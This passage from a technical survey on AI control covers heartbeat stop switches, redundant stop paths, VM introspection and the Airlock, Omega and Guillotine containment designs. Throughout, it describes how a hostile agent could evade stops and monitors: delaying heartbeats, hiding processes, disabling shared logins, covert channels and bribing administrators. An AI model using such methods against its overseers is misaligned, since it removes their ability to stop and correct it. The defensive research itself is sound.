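The untrusted software carries the tickets but cannot create them, so the timer needs no network connection of its own. In one version, the timer ran on a separate chip costing under three dollars in bulk, with a wire to the main board's reset pin. The timer logic took 200 lines of C, and signature checking took about 3,600 more. After a reset, protected start-up code runs first and loads only software that the administrator has approved. Without that code, a compromised device might restart into the same compromised software.

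The nonce also defeats an attacker who deliberately delays heartbeats. Many systems restart the countdown whenever a heartbeat arrives, so a slow message postpones the deadline, as Chen, Toueg and Aguilera noted in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (2000). Suppose heartbeats leave every second and the timer allows three seconds. By storing heartbeats and releasing one every three seconds, in order, the attacker makes an hour's worth last three hours. The agent then runs for two hours after the engineer withdraws permission, although every message is authentic and the counter keeps rising. Chen and colleagues count each deadline from the time of sending, which requires synchronised clocks. A timer that issues one nonce at a time does not need them and limits the attacker's store to one ticket.

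Both the timer and the *actuator*, the part that stops the supervised system, have to be outside that system. If the agent's own program counts the missed heartbeats, the agent can stop counting. If the timer is separate but sends a shutdown request to the agent's operating system, the operating system can ignore it. The actuator should therefore be something like a reset pin, a power supply or the provider's control over the virtual machine.

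A reset affects only the rented server, but expiring credentials can limit some of what the agent does elsewhere. If the script needs a five-minute credential to delete backups from the storage service, the deletions stop within five minutes of the last renewal, wherever the script is running. The agent may also have delegated work to other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents.

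The company must also decide when to renew the agent's permission to run. An automatic heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is still running. Renewing permission only while complete logs are arriving would be better, because blocking the monitoring channel would then also stop the agent.

### How many missed heartbeats to allow

Suppose a heartbeat is sent every *t* seconds and the switch acts after *k* consecutive misses. If someone cuts the line just after a heartbeat, the switch acts about *k* × *t* seconds later, and the agent stops once the shutdown finishes. A smaller *k* stops the agent sooner but causes more false stops.

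A false stop occurs when one heartbeat arrives and the next *k* do not. If the network loses each heartbeat independently with probability *p*, the chance of this at any given heartbeat is

(1 − *p*) × *p*ᵏ.

With one heartbeat per second, there are 86,400 chances a day for a false stop. For *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 3, each machine has about 0.086 false stops per day, or one every twelve days. That rate may be tolerable for one machine, but not for a company running 1,000 machines, which would have about 86 false stops a day. Raising *k* to 5 reduces the total to fewer than 0.01 a day across the whole fleet and adds two seconds of delay.

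Chen and colleagues' formula reduces to this one when messages arrive in much less time than the interval between them. They designed it for programs that watch for crashes in other programs, but the arithmetic is the same for a timer awaiting permission. In their worked example, also with 1% loss, the monitor must detect a crash within 30 seconds and raise at most one false alarm a month on average. A heartbeat every 9.97 seconds meets both requirements. At that maximum rate, a fleet of 1,000 machines would have about 33 false alarms a day.

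Independence is the weak assumption. Networks tend to lose messages in runs, because a congested link or a restarting router drops everything for a while. Sotoma and Madeira (2003), in *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts*, call such bursts very common on wide-area networks and extend the analysis to cover them. A simpler model is enough to show the damage. Let *r* be the chance that the network loses a heartbeat when it has just lost the previous one. The chance of a false stop at any heartbeat becomes

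*p* × (1 − *r*) × *r*ᵏ⁻¹,

which equals the earlier formula when *r* = *p*. The table keeps the average loss at 1% and sets *r* to 0.5, an illustrative value at which the average run of losses is only two heartbeats long.

| Misses allowed (*k*) | Approximate delay before the switch acts | False stops a day across 1,000 machines, independent losses | The same, with *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 s | 8,600 | 216,000 |
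| 3 | 3 s | 86 | 108,000 |
| 5 | 5 s | 0.009 | 27,000 |
| 10 | 10 s | Effectively none | 840 |
| 27 | 27 s | Effectively none | 0.006 |

So the same average loss rate can require a timeout of five seconds or 27. If the script deletes 20 files a second, the company would lose 100 files before the shutdown begins with the shorter timeout and 540 with the longer one. The company should measure how long its network's outages last, since the average loss rate is a poor guide to their length.

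Sending heartbeats more often does little to prevent false stops during an outage, because a two-second outage removes two heartbeats at one per second and four at two per second. With two per second and six misses allowed, the delay is still three seconds, and the first formula predicts almost no false stops. But Chen and colleagues caution that losses are independent only if heartbeats are far enough apart, and how far depends on the system.

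Machines also share equipment. If a switch serving all 1,000 machines fails for ten seconds, a five-second timeout stops the whole fleet at once. A failure of the server that issues permission does the same. The daily average can be low even if, on rare days, every machine stops.

The protocol's rule of 2.5 intervals corresponds to *k* = 2 and, according to its specification, tolerates one lost heartbeat and some variation in delay. That is probably reasonable for a status display, where a false notice only makes someone glance at the screen. On a network that loses 1% of messages, it would be far too sensitive for a mechanism that kills jobs.

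### Two stop paths with a shared weakness

An engineer may want a second way to stop the agent in case the first fails. Suppose she can either use the switch or power off the virtual machine from the provider's console. Each path may fail without anyone noticing until the next test or until she needs it. Safety engineers call the chance that a protection fails when needed its *probability of failure on demand*, and have standard formulas for it.

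Let λ be the rate of such hidden failures for one path and τ the time between tests. Take λ as one in a million per hour, about one failure in 114 years, and τ as a year, or 8,760 hours. A failure at a random moment stays hidden for half a year on average, so one path has a probability of failure of

λτ/2 = 0.0044, or about 1 in 230.

With two independent paths, both have to fail before the engineer is helpless. The chance that both have failed by time *s* after a test is about (λ*s*)², and its average over the year is

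(λτ)²/3 = 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 39,000.

The 3 also has a direct explanation. Lundteigen and Rausand show in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* that when two failures fall in the same interval, the second occurs, on average, with a third of the interval left before the next test.

This result assumes that nothing can break both paths. In practice, both may depend on the same login service, the same office network or the same engineer's laptop. The *beta-factor* model assigns a fraction β of each path's failures to causes that disable both together. exida, a company specialising in industrial safety, gives the simplified formula as

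((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2.

The first term covers separate failures, where both paths must fail for the command to be lost. The second covers shared failures, which disable both paths at once, so the pair is treated as a single path. With β = 0.05, the terms are 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, for a total of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 4,100. The pair is more than nine times as likely to fail when one failure in twenty is shared as when none are, and shared causes account for nine tenths of the total.

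A third path of the same kind would hardly help, because it would almost eliminate the first term but leave the second, for a result of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. The plain model probably overstates this a little, because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every path. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* describes a correction for the number of paths and how many must work. Testing more often helps much more than adding a path. If the engineer tests both paths every month, the result falls to 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is lower than the result for two fully independent paths tested yearly.

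The 5% here is an assumption. Industries with long operating histories can do better than assume a value. For example, *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) bases its beta factors on operating experience. A company that has just built a stop path for an agent has no such history.

These calculations cover only accidental faults, and β is the share of those faults that hit both paths. An agent or intruder that wants to prevent a stop will look for the login service that both paths use and disable it when a stop is most needed. The figure of 1 in 4,100 does not apply to such an attack, which depends on whether the attacker can reach that service. The calculation is still useful for design because it shows that separating the two logins helps more than adding a third path behind the same login.

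Reversing the default changes which failures are dangerous. A broken network now stops the agent, so the company finds out at once. A timer that never expires or a relay that sticks still goes unnoticed, but duplicating these parts helps. Two timers, either of which can stop the agent, protect against one of them sticking, but they produce about twice as many false stops if they listen over separate networks.

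### What a fail-safe default costs

Stopping is not always safe. If the script stops halfway through replacing a set of backups, the company may have neither the old set nor the new one. Xu and colleagues list interrupted operations and lost data in memory among the drawbacks of a timer that resets without negotiation. Their full design gives the device's software the timer's expiry time so that it can save its work or restart when convenient, but an adversarial agent would then also know how long it has left.

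The safe state therefore depends on the task. For a lift controller, Xu and colleagues suggest a restricted program that keeps the lift running with its network connection off. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes narrowing an agent's scope where full termination would cause significant loss. In the backup example, the storage service could refuse further deletions after three missed heartbeats, because few tasks need to keep deleting things while nobody is in contact. It could then let the provider power off the server after thirty missed heartbeats.

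A second drawback is denial of service. If losing the connection triggers a stop, anyone who can cut the connection can halt the company's work, including people who could never have forged a command. Xu and colleagues assume that nobody can block the network indefinitely, and cite Symantec's figure that fewer than 1% of network-flooding attacks in one quarter of 2015 lasted more than 24 hours. They suggest that the initial timeout could be a day, which would outlast most such attacks. But compromised software could then run for up to a day before the forced reset. That delay is acceptable for an air-quality sensor but far too long if a script is deleting backups. A company that wants a timeout of seconds must either accept that a short attack will stop its agents or pay for a second network.

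False stops are most likely to defeat the mechanism by creating pressure to disable it. If a fleet has 86 false stops a day and each takes ten minutes to investigate, staff spend more than fourteen hours a day on them. Reliability engineers have reason to count this burden as well as failures to act. The method in Lundteigen (2007) estimates both the production lost to false activations and the chance that a safety function fails. A team under a deadline may lengthen the timeout to an hour, or write a script that renews every permit automatically. With the script in place, the dashboard still shows valid permits and a working timer, but the agent keeps running whether or not anyone is watching it.

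## Prototypes that place the supervisor in a separate virtual machine

The engineer's switch, timer and log must run somewhere the agent cannot take over. A second virtual machine on the same server is an obvious candidate, because hypervisors already isolate customers' virtual machines from each other. Researchers have used this isolation for monitoring since the early 2000s, first to catch human intruders and more recently to supervise AI agents.

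### Watching a virtual machine from outside

In 2003, a company could run an intrusion detector either on the machine it watched or on the network. A detector on the machine could inspect every file and process, but an intruder who took over the machine could disable it. A detector on the network was harder to attack but could inspect only traffic. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes a detector that combines the advantages of both. It runs outside the watched virtual machine, and the hypervisor gives it access to that machine's memory and registers. Garfinkel and Rosenblum called this *virtual machine introspection*.

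The Livewire prototype checked the monitored machine with short policy programs. One retrieved a list of the machine's running processes over a remote login and compared it with a list built from the machine's memory. A mismatch meant something was hiding a process. Another program had the hypervisor make sensitive parts of the kernel read-only, so that even code with the kernel's own privileges couldn't change them.

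Garfinkel and Rosenblum then installed a selection of publicly available attack tools. The comparison of process lists worked especially well against tools that hid processes, and the write protection stopped all three that tried to plant a backdoor in the kernel. But the tools were not designed to evade a detector in a separate virtual machine, so the results are weak evidence of how well the prototype would work against an intruder who expects one.

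Livewire also failed safely. Whenever the monitored machine tried to change something protected, the hypervisor suspended it until the detector allowed it to continue, so the machine stayed suspended if the detector crashed. The detector could also suspend or restart the machine at any other time. Software inside could not prevent this, because a suspended machine gets no processor time. The same design would let a supervisor stop an AI agent at any time, and would keep the agent suspended if the supervisor crashed during a check.

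### The semantic gap

A hypervisor sees bytes and registers, while an overseer wants to know about files and processes. Researchers call this difference the *semantic gap*. Suppose the engineer's monitor needs to find out whether the backup script is still running. Linux keeps a record of more than 50 fields for each process and links the records in a list. Jain, Baig and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2014 review of introspection research, describe the usual method:

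1. The monitor looks up the address where the list begins.
2. It lays the known format of a process record over the bytes at that address and reads the fields.
3. It follows the pointer in that record to the next one, and repeats this until it has covered the whole list.

The monitored kernel can rewrite all the data this method reads. An agent that controlled the kernel could remove the script's record from the list and still give the script processor time. The monitor would then read the memory correctly but wrongly report that the script had ended. The monitor could instead search all memory for anything that resembles a process record, but Jain and colleagues note that such searches raise false alarms when they run while the kernel is partway through an update. The agent could also hide the script's code in a thread of a legitimate system process.

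Attackers were already using a similar trick in 2003. Some detectors checked the kernel's system call table for changes, so attackers left that table alone and redirected the kernel to a different one. Livewire countered this by write-protecting the memory and registers that the redirection had to change. But the kernel constantly changes many other structures as it runs, and Garfinkel and Rosenblum acknowledged that they had left many of these unprotected. They also warned that a watched machine could attack the detector through the data the detector reads, for example with a list that loops back on itself and could keep the detector reading forever.

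Speed is another limitation. According to a review by Jain and colleagues, a search of kernel memory takes from tens of milliseconds to several minutes, so most tools search only periodically. An attacker can make a change and undo it between searches. They also concluded that every existing solution to the semantic gap implicitly assumed that the watched machine's operating system was benign, which often contradicted the reason for using introspection. Researchers had largely worked out how to interpret memory, but not how to do so securely when an attacker controls it.

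The semantic gap therefore weakens the monitoring channel much more than the command channel. An agent that controls its kernel may be able to deceive an introspecting monitor, but it cannot stop the hypervisor from suspending its virtual machine.

A company that rents its server also has to trust the provider and the hypervisor, because the monitor can read the agent's memory only if the host can. A confidential virtual machine keeps the host out of the agent's memory, which also prevents this type of introspection. Hypervisors are smaller targets than general operating systems. Jain and colleagues counted 0.5 million lines of code in Xen, a widely used hypervisor, and 12 million in Linux. Over about eight years, Xen had 24 published vulnerabilities and the Linux kernel had 903.

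### Airlock's two confidential virtual machines

*Airlock*, by Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft, avoids most of the semantic gap because it controls what can enter and leave the agent's machine instead of trying to read the agent's memory.

The agent runs in one confidential virtual machine with its tools, its sub-agents and the program that calls the language model. The supervisor runs in another with the *gateway*, which the engineer uses to create the agent, set its policies and communicate with it. Both machines use an adapted version of OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents under a policy. The agent's machine has two virtual devices, one for files and one for connections, and the supervisor's machine serves both. The agent's machine has no disk or network card that it can use independently.

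Normally the host would carry data between two virtual machines and could read or alter it on the way. Airlock gives this job to the Realm Management Monitor, a small piece of firmware that manages confidential virtual machines on Arm processors. It sets up the link as follows:

1. Each machine gives the firmware a policy that identifies the other machine by a fingerprint of its initial software.
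2. The firmware checks that the two policies agree and that the fingerprints match its own measurements.
3. It makes one region of memory available to these two machines and no others.
4. It removes any memory that the agent's machine shares with the host and prevents it from sharing more.

Neither the agent nor the host can change the policies afterwards. The supervisor's attestation includes them, so the engineer can check remotely that the link is exclusive.

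Each machine also needs a way to signal the other when it has written to the shared memory. The firmware delivers these signals through an interrupt slot that it reserves for them and hides from the host. The host cannot forge a signal, although with present interrupt controllers it can detect that one is being delivered.

### One file write and one web request

Suppose that the clean-up script writes a list of the remaining backups to a file.

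1. The script asks the kernel of its own machine to open the file. The kernel puts a request in the shared memory, and the firmware signals the supervisor's machine.
2. A file server there looks up the path. It refuses to follow any link that leads outside the directory it has made available to the agent.
3. A policy engine decides whether the agent may write to that path. If so, the file server opens the file on its own disk and replies.
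4. The script writes its list. The agent's kernel may hold the data in memory for a while and send it later, which saves time.
5. When the data arrives, the file server writes it to disk and the supervisor's machine logs the operation.

Now suppose the script asks the cloud storage service how much space the backups occupy, which requires the company's access key. A small program called the *broker*, which runs beside the agent, intercepts the connection attempt and forwards it through the shared memory. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the network policy, and has the connection recorded in an external log before it opens. The agent only ever has a fake key, so the supervisor replaces it with the real one, sends the request through its own network card and passes the reply back.

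An agent that took over its kernel could disable the broker, but it would gain no other route to the network. It could write anything into the shared memory, but the supervisor would treat it as another request to check. The agent also could not read the real key from the supervisor's machine, but Abdollahi and colleagues note that a badly written service might include the key in a reply.

Some of the semantic gap remains in the file requests, because the agent's kernel reports which user account in the agent's machine made each one. The engineer's file policy applies to the agent's account, while separate rules, loaded at start-up, cover the administrator account. An agent in control of the kernel could presumably label its requests as the administrator's and escape the engineer's policy. The start-up rules would still apply, so the company should write them as if the agent were the administrator.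 Like any reference monitor, Airlock lets a mistaken deletion through if the policy permits it.

### What the Airlock tests measured

No commercial processor with Arm's confidential-computing features was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues used two substitutes. They used an emulator, which does not reproduce the timing of real hardware, to check that the system worked. They measured speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, an inexpensive development board whose processor lacks the isolation hardware and imitates it in software, so the speeds are approximate. They did not test the prototype against attacks, and based their case for its security on its design.

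In 50,000 exchanges between the two machines, the median round trip for a signal and its reply took 9.9 microseconds when the firmware carried the signals, down from 38.5 when the host did. For bulk transfers, socket throughput was 51 to 70% lower than between two processes in a single virtual machine, although very short messages arrived slightly faster. Most file operations had at most 14% overhead, but the median delay rose to 2.5 times the baseline for a series of small writes that each had to reach the disk before the next began.

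The researchers then ran the agent OpenClaw on 12 tasks from a public benchmark. They ran each task six times with Airlock and six times with all of OpenShell in one confidential virtual machine. The external log was off in both cases.

| Average per task | One machine | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 65.9 s | 65.2 s | −1% |
| Remote tools, such as web search | 4.3 s | 5.5 s | +28% |
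| Local work on the board | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |

The 33% increase in local time is a better measure of the slowdown Airlock itself causes than the 7% increase in total task time, because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Total time would increase by a larger percentage for a coding agent that compiled large programs or used a faster model. The 7% is also uncertain because the agent did not solve a task the same way every time. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner with Airlock, but the agent took fewer steps on them, and local time per step rose 28%.

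The baseline was itself a confidential virtual machine, so these figures exclude any slowdown from moving an agent from an ordinary virtual machine to a confidential one. Abdollahi and colleagues did not assess whether the agent's answers were correct. Still, a slowdown of this size seems unlikely to prevent a company from adopting the design.

### How far Airlock's guarantees reach

Airlock's trusted computing base is large. The prototype added only 629 lines to the firmware, but the supervisor's machine contains a full Linux kernel as well as the gateway, supervisor, policy engine, file server and log service. A reference monitor must be small enough to verify, and Airlock's is far from that.

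In Airlock, the agent can reach the supervisor's machine only through the two devices and the firmware's signals. This interface is much narrower than the hundreds of system calls that a container's programs can make to the kernel they share. But everything behind the two devices has to handle hostile input without error. In the default configuration, the supervisor's kernel processes the connection data that the agent's machine writes, because this was faster on the board. A flaw in that code could give the agent control of the supervisor's kernel, and with it the policies and the real access keys. Only the log entries already stored elsewhere would survive.

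Besides denial of service, Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and violations of the hardware's own guarantees. The hardware exclusion matters because security researchers have broken the isolation of confidential virtual machines on commercial processors. One of the remaining covert channels between agent and host runs through the virtual devices' settings, because the agent's machine still has to consult the host about them and could hide information in the values or timing of its requests.

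### What a stop command achieves in Airlock

When the engineer presses stop, her command can reach the gateway without passing through the agent's machine. The supervisor could then refuse new connections, close existing ones and stop answering file requests. If the backups are on the disk that the supervisor's machine controls, the deletions stop, because the script can only delete files through that machine. If they are in the storage service, the script cannot send more requests, but the service may still complete those it has accepted. A single request to delete a thousand files could be impossible to cancel. The agent also loses access to its model.

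Cutting off file access abruptly loses any data that the agent's kernel still holds and has not yet sent to the disk, and a half-written backup may be useless.

A milder order to restrict the agent could take effect more slowly than the engineer expects. The policy engine sets a program's rights to a file when the program opens it, and those rights last until the file is closed. A new rule against writing might therefore not apply to a file that the script already has open. To ensure that the rule applies, the supervisor would have to close the agent's open files as well as change the policy.

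None of these measures stops the agent's machine from computing. OpenShell starts the agent's container through a *launcher* inside that machine, and a request to end the container would probably also go through the launcher. An agent that controlled the machine's kernel could ignore that request, so the host would have to suspend the machine.

With an honest host, this is a minor inconvenience, because the engineer can power off the agent's machine from the provider's console after the supervisor cuts the agent off. A hostile host could leave the machine running while the console showed it as off. The supervisor could confirm that it had closed the agent's connections, but it could not independently check whether the agent was still running.

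The importance of this gap depends on where the model runs. The engineer's coding agent relies on a model in another data centre, so it can do little without a network. If the company ran the model inside the agent's machine, the agent could keep reasoning after the stop command and pass results to a colluding host through a covert channel. The host could give it a way to reach the outside world, although the company's access keys would remain in the supervisor's machine.

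The firmware could close some of this gap. The host must go through it each time it starts running the agent's machine on a processor core, and the firmware can already interrupt a core to deliver a signal. It could therefore require an unexpired permit from the supervisor and stop the agent's machine when the permit ran out. The agent would then stop if the host delayed the engineer's command or denied the supervisor processor time. Abdollahi and colleagues do not propose this design, which would add code to the most sensitive part of the system and require a clock that the host could not alter.

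### Omega: one machine with several privilege levels

Airlock needs two confidential virtual machines for each agent. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, consider even one per agent impractical for a provider that runs thousands of agents. On their server, a confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start, and they put the limit with AMD's technology at roughly 500 per server. Their design, Omega, therefore places many agents and their supervisor in a single confidential virtual machine.

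Omega separates them with a feature of AMD processors that divides a confidential virtual machine into privilege levels. For each page of memory, the hardware records which levels may use it. Level 0 is the most privileged, the reverse of Arm's numbering.

| Level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A small trusted monitor | Measures the software at start-up and sets the permissions of the lower levels |
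| 1 | The supervisor, on a Linux system | Starts, schedules and deletes agents, checks their requests and keeps the log |
| 2 | The agents and the program that runs the language model | The agents' work |

Agents cannot use the network or the disk directly and have to go through level 1. They all run at the same privilege level, so level 1 separates them by setting up a memory map for each. The design extends the protection to a confidential graphics processor, so the model can run under the same supervision as the agents.

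Omega's policies apply to calls that agents make to tools and to each other. They can restrict which tool is called, what values it receives and how many calls are made, or require the user's approval. For instance, the engineer could allow the agent 20 calls to a backup-deletion tool and require her approval for more. This gives finer control than a list of permitted files and web addresses. It would have limited the damage from the faulty script if the tool deleted one backup per call.

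A stop command also has more effect than in Airlock when the host is honest. Level 1 schedules the agents and can delete one, so it can halt an agent's computation without going to the provider's console or disturbing the other agents in the machine. A hostile host largely removes this advantage. On AMD's processors, a change of privilege level goes through the hypervisor, which could keep running level 2 and never return to level 1. The agents would then keep computing but, as in Airlock, could not reach files or the network without the supervisor's help.

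### What the Omega tests measured

Bodea and colleagues tested their prototype without privilege-level isolation, which they had not yet built into it, and without the checks on start-up software. They estimated separately how much time isolation would add. Switching between levels and back took 24,465 processor cycles, or about 0.01 milliseconds. By their count, an agent calls the supervisor three times at the start and twice per turn, and each call requires two of these round trips. Switching would therefore add about half a millisecond to a ten-turn task. That is negligible if the count is right, but the estimate excludes any other work that isolation might require.

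In the prototype, agents that shared one machine started 181 times faster than agents that each had their own confidential virtual machine, and a group of them used about a tenth of the memory. These savings are large enough to give an AI provider a strong reason to consider the design. Each turn of a web-browsing task took 5 to 20% less time than with separate confidential machines, but 36% more than with ordinary containers.

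Bodea and colleagues also tested the policies against five kinds of planted instruction, such as one telling the agent to email a file of access keys to a stranger. They used 20 prompts for each kind and averaged ten runs. Without a policy, the model made the harmful call in 90 to 100% of cases. With the policies, no attack succeeded, although for one kind this assumes that the user refuses when asked to approve a changed money transfer.

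Those attacks tried to mislead the model, and none tried to break out of level 2 or tamper with the supervisor. They therefore tested the rules, which the researchers wrote with each attack in mind, but not the separation between supervisor and agent. Blocking the harmful calls also did not fully restore the agent's usefulness. The best of three models made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal conditions, but only 81% with planted instructions and the policy in force.

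Omega has one formal proof, produced with an automated prover. It shows that a user who accepts the system's attestation report is dealing with a genuine Omega machine and has a result that this machine computed. The proof assumes that the hardware's reports are correct. It doesn't cover availability, because its model lets an attacker drop any message and therefore block all service.

### Which compromises each design survives

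The table compares the three arrangements as their designers intended them to work.

| What the attacker controls | Introspection from the host | Airlock | Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's program only | The monitor and the stop command survive | Both survive | Both survive |
| The kernel that serves the agent | The stop command survives, but the monitor may misread what it sees | The supervisor's network limits, access keys and log survive | The supervisor is lost, because it relies on the same kernel |
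| The supervisor's software | Monitoring is lost, but the hypervisor can survive if it is isolated from the monitor | Policies and access keys are lost | Control of every agent in the machine is lost |
| The host, which tries to read or alter memory | Everything is lost | The supervisor survives | The supervisor survives |
| The host, which withholds processor time | Commands may never take effect | The agent may keep computing without files or a network | The agents may keep computing without files or a network |

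The second row shows the main difference between nested and peer machines. In Airlock, the agent has its own kernel, so even if it takes over that kernel, it is still in a separate machine from the supervisor. Omega's agents do not have their own kernels. The Linux system at level 1 handles their requests and also supports the supervisor, so one serious flaw there would expose the supervisor and all the other agents. The monitor at level 0 would survive, but it is designed to measure software and set permissions, so it could not take over the supervisor's work.

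Airlock's threat model is stricter than Omega's because it assumes that the agent controls its whole machine. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component will behave as expected once Omega has verified its software, and they do not try to defend against the component being compromised later. That assumption is weak for oversight, because an agent running exactly the software its developer approved can still pick up hostile instructions from a web page.

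A company with a few agents that have access to important systems could probably afford a second machine for each, and would benefit considerably. Omega's lower cost would suit a provider with ten thousand short-lived agents better, and the provider could limit the damage from a break-in by giving each customer a separate confidential machine.

The choice may also depend on the processor. Abdollahi and colleagues expect that Intel's confidential-computing firmware could support Airlock's shared memory and signals, but consider AMD's system more difficult. They suggest two alternatives. The supervisor could run at a higher privilege level inside the agent's own machine, which would make Airlock resemble Omega, or it could run on a separate processor on the network card.

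## Hardware designs with separate cores, stop circuits and management processors

In Airlock and Omega, the supervisor and the agent share the same processor cores, so the supervisor can run only when the host schedules it. Hardware designers can remove that dependence by giving the supervisor its own processor. Some have proposed new chips for this, and data centres already contain separate controllers that can cut off a server.

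### Guillotine's two kinds of core

*Guillotine*, the containment design by Mickens and colleagues, separates the AI model from its supervisor most completely. An ordinary processor runs a hypervisor and its virtual machines on the same cores, where timing channels can leak information between them. A Guillotine machine would have *model cores*, which run only the model's software once the machine has started, and *hypervisor cores*, which run only the supervisor. Each kind would have its own memory and caches, and no wire would lead from a model core to the supervisor's memory.

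Control runs in one direction, over dedicated wires that the model cores cannot use. Through them, a hypervisor core can:

- pause a model core, run it one instruction at a time or turn it off;
- read and change the registers and memory of a paused core;
- watch for the moment when a model core uses a chosen piece of code or memory;
- clear the caches and other internal state where a model might hide information;
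- prevent a model core from creating new executable code.

None of this depends on software on the model core, and no host controls when the supervisor runs. A stop command that reached the hypervisor cores would therefore work even if the model controlled everything on its own side.

The ban on new executable code is probably the least useful item for a coding agent. The agent could still write and run a faulty clean-up script, because the processor treats a script as data, which an interpreter already in memory reads and carries out. The ban would also break many programming languages that speed programs up by compiling them as they run.

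A model core cannot directly operate a network card, disk or GPU. It writes a request in memory it shares with a hypervisor core, then sends that core an *interrupt*, a signal that makes a processor pause its current work. The hypervisor core examines the request, operates the device and leaves the result in the shared memory. Mickens and colleagues call such a connection a *port*, and the supervisor decides which ports a model gets. A filter limits the rate of interrupts so that a model cannot keep the supervisor busy handling them. iPhones already use a similar filter to protect their separate security processor.

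Ports carry data both ways, so a hostile model would probably attack them. The supervisor's code has to interpret every request correctly, including requests for complicated devices such as GPUs. Formally verifying that code would mean going beyond the seL4 proofs, which do not cover device drivers. The trusted computing base also includes a detector that decides when the model is misbehaving, but the design does not specify how the detector works.

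### A design without a prototype

Mickens and colleagues presented Guillotine in a nine-page paper at an operating-systems workshop in 2025. They had not built or simulated any part of it and reported no measurements. No working version appears to have been published since. They acknowledge that their account of the danger is speculative, because the models they have in mind did not exist when they wrote.

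The lack of measurements matters most for speed. Language models produce text one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token takes many separate GPU operations. Suppose each token needs 500 requests to the GPU and takes 20 milliseconds to produce. In Airlock, a signal to the supervisor and its reply took about 10 microseconds. At that rate, the requests would add 5 milliseconds per token, a slowdown of 25%. The supervisor could reduce this by accepting requests in batches, but it would then have to examine each batch as a whole. The figures of 500 requests and 20 milliseconds are guesses about a machine that does not exist, and dedicated wiring might be much faster than Airlock's inexpensive test board.

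A prototype in silicon would also take a long time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility assessment, finds that enforcement built into chips is still largely theoretical. It treats development time as a central constraint, because designing new hardware takes years and replacing the hardware already in use takes even longer.

### Six levels of isolation

In Guillotine, overseers can respond in several ways short of destroying the machine. They do this from a *control console*, an administrator's computer with its own wiring to the hypervisor cores.

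| Level | Condition of the model | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Uses its ports under the normal rules | – |
| Probation | Works with restricted inputs or outputs, or with extra logging | A vote |
| Severed | Has no working ports, but its cores stay on | A vote |
| Offline | All cores are off, and the power and network cables are disconnected | A vote and reconnected cables |
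| Decapitation | As offline, but with the cables physically damaged | A vote and new cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse has destroyed the equipment | Nothing can undo it |

Investigators would usually prefer the severed level, because the supervisor can still examine the model's memory and registers or give it simulated responses to see what it does. Turning the cores off erases most of that evidence.

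The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange heartbeats. The machine goes offline if either side stops receiving them or if the supervisor's software fails an internal check. This is a fail-safe default, but it skips the severed level and so destroys evidence that might explain why contact was lost. Mickens and colleagues do not specify how often heartbeats are sent or how many can be missed. With dedicated wiring, a congested network should not cause false stops, although a loose connector could.

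In the backup example, the Guillotine machine would be in the model provider's data centre, so the engineer would still need a separate way to stop the script on the company's rented server.

### Five votes to relax and three to tighten

Seven administrators share the control console. At least five must agree, through a tamper-resistant device that holds cryptographic keys, before the console can relax the isolation. Only three have to agree to tighten it. The supervisor's software can also tighten the isolation without a vote, but can never relax it.

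Suppose that up to four of the seven administrators are corrupt, perhaps because the model has bribed or deceived them. They cannot relax the isolation by themselves, because that takes five administrators. At least three honest administrators remain, and tightening the isolation takes only three.

With *n* administrators, *r* votes needed to relax restrictions and *t* to tighten them, *c* corrupt administrators cannot release the model while *c* ≤ *r* − 1, and cannot block containment while *c* ≤ *n* − *t*. The two limits are equal when *r* + *t* = *n* + 1, as they are here, since 5 + 3 = 7 + 1. If tightening took four votes, four corrupt administrators could block it. If it took two, five could no longer block it, but they could still reverse the decision.

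This arithmetic assumes that every honest administrator can vote in time. If four administrators are corrupt, all three honest ones must respond, and one might be asleep or on a plane. The last column of the table assumes that each honest administrator answers within five minutes with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and that the corrupt ones refuse to help.

| Corrupt administrators | Can they release the model? | Can they shut it down and keep it down? | Chance that the honest ones can tighten isolation within five minutes |
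|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | 99.5% |
| 1 | No | No | 98.3% |
| 2 | No | No | 94.2% |
| 3 | No | Yes | 81.9% |
| 4 | No | Yes | 51.2% |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | 0% |

Four corrupt administrators cannot veto containment, but they would have about an even chance of delaying it beyond five minutes. The real chance could be higher, because a failed paging service or a holiday could make several people unreachable at once. Automatic tightening covers some of this risk, but only when the detector flags the problem.

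Three corrupt administrators can also force a needless shutdown, and the four honest ones can't reverse it because that takes five votes. Mickens and colleagues accept a bias towards safety, and an unnecessary shutdown is usually the less harmful mistake. But their rule makes no exception for the two destructive levels, so the same three people could order the data centre flooded. A sensible rule would let three administrators take the machine offline but require five to destroy it, since an offline machine poses little immediate danger.

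Voting protects against corrupt administrators better than against misinformed ones. If all seven rely on the same false display, the model may get the votes it needs without corrupting any of them. The console is another shared point of failure. Mickens and colleagues do not specify whether the hypervisor cores check the votes themselves or accept the console's report of the result. If they accept the report, anyone who controls the console can ignore the actual count.

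### A stop circuit inside the GPU

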